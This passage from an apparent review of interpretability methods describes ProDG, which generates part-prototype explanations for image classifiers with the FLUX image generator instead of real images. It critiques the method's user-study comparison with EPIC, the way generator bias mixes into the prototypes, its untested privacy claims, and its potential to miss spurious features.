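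A third remedy is to generate the examples. In May 2026, the group behind EPIC, the part-prototype method for existing networks, introduced a version that needs no real pictures. Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026), in *ProDG*, use an image generator called FLUX, which turns text prompts into pictures. The program works as follows:

1. It generates pictures from the names of the classes. For each channel of the classifier, it finds the name whose pictures give the highest purity, EPIC's measure of how far one channel dominates the others.
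2. It adjusts a matrix that mixes the channels, so that purity rises. As in EPIC, the classifier's outputs stay the same.
3. It keeps the matrix fixed and adjusts the numbers that represent each prompt, again to raise purity. One penalty keeps the prompts close to the original class names, and another discourages pictures for the same channel from looking alike.
4. It alternates between the last two steps, then uses the finished prompts to generate prototypes and draws a box around the part of each that activates the channel.

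In a user study with ImageNet pictures, people saw two explanations, one built from classes that strongly activated the network and one from random classes, and correctly picked the former 73% of the time. Borycki and colleagues list 57% for EPIC, the same result as in EPIC's own study, where people had to choose between the network's two highest-scoring labels. If the figure comes from that study, the comparison is unfair, because a random class is easier to rule out than a high-scoring one.

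Generated prototypes can't show what the network learned from. They also mix the classifier's preferences with the generator's. Görgün and colleagues raise this problem for all feature visualisations that rely on a generative model. Borycki and colleagues accept that their method may fail on subjects the generator wasn't trained on, and recommend switching to a specialised generator for these. But training a generator of chest X-rays requires chest X-rays, which brings back the problem of access to data.

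Generating pictures does not guarantee privacy either. Görgün and colleagues note that related techniques can reconstruct input images from a model's outputs. Borycki and colleagues present their method as privacy-preserving, but they evaluate accuracy, variety and people's judgements, not whether the pictures reveal anything about the training data.

The method could also miss the errors that real training images expose best. A generator that starts from the word "sheep" and is penalized for moving far from it might never draw the red square that Bacha and George's network relied on.
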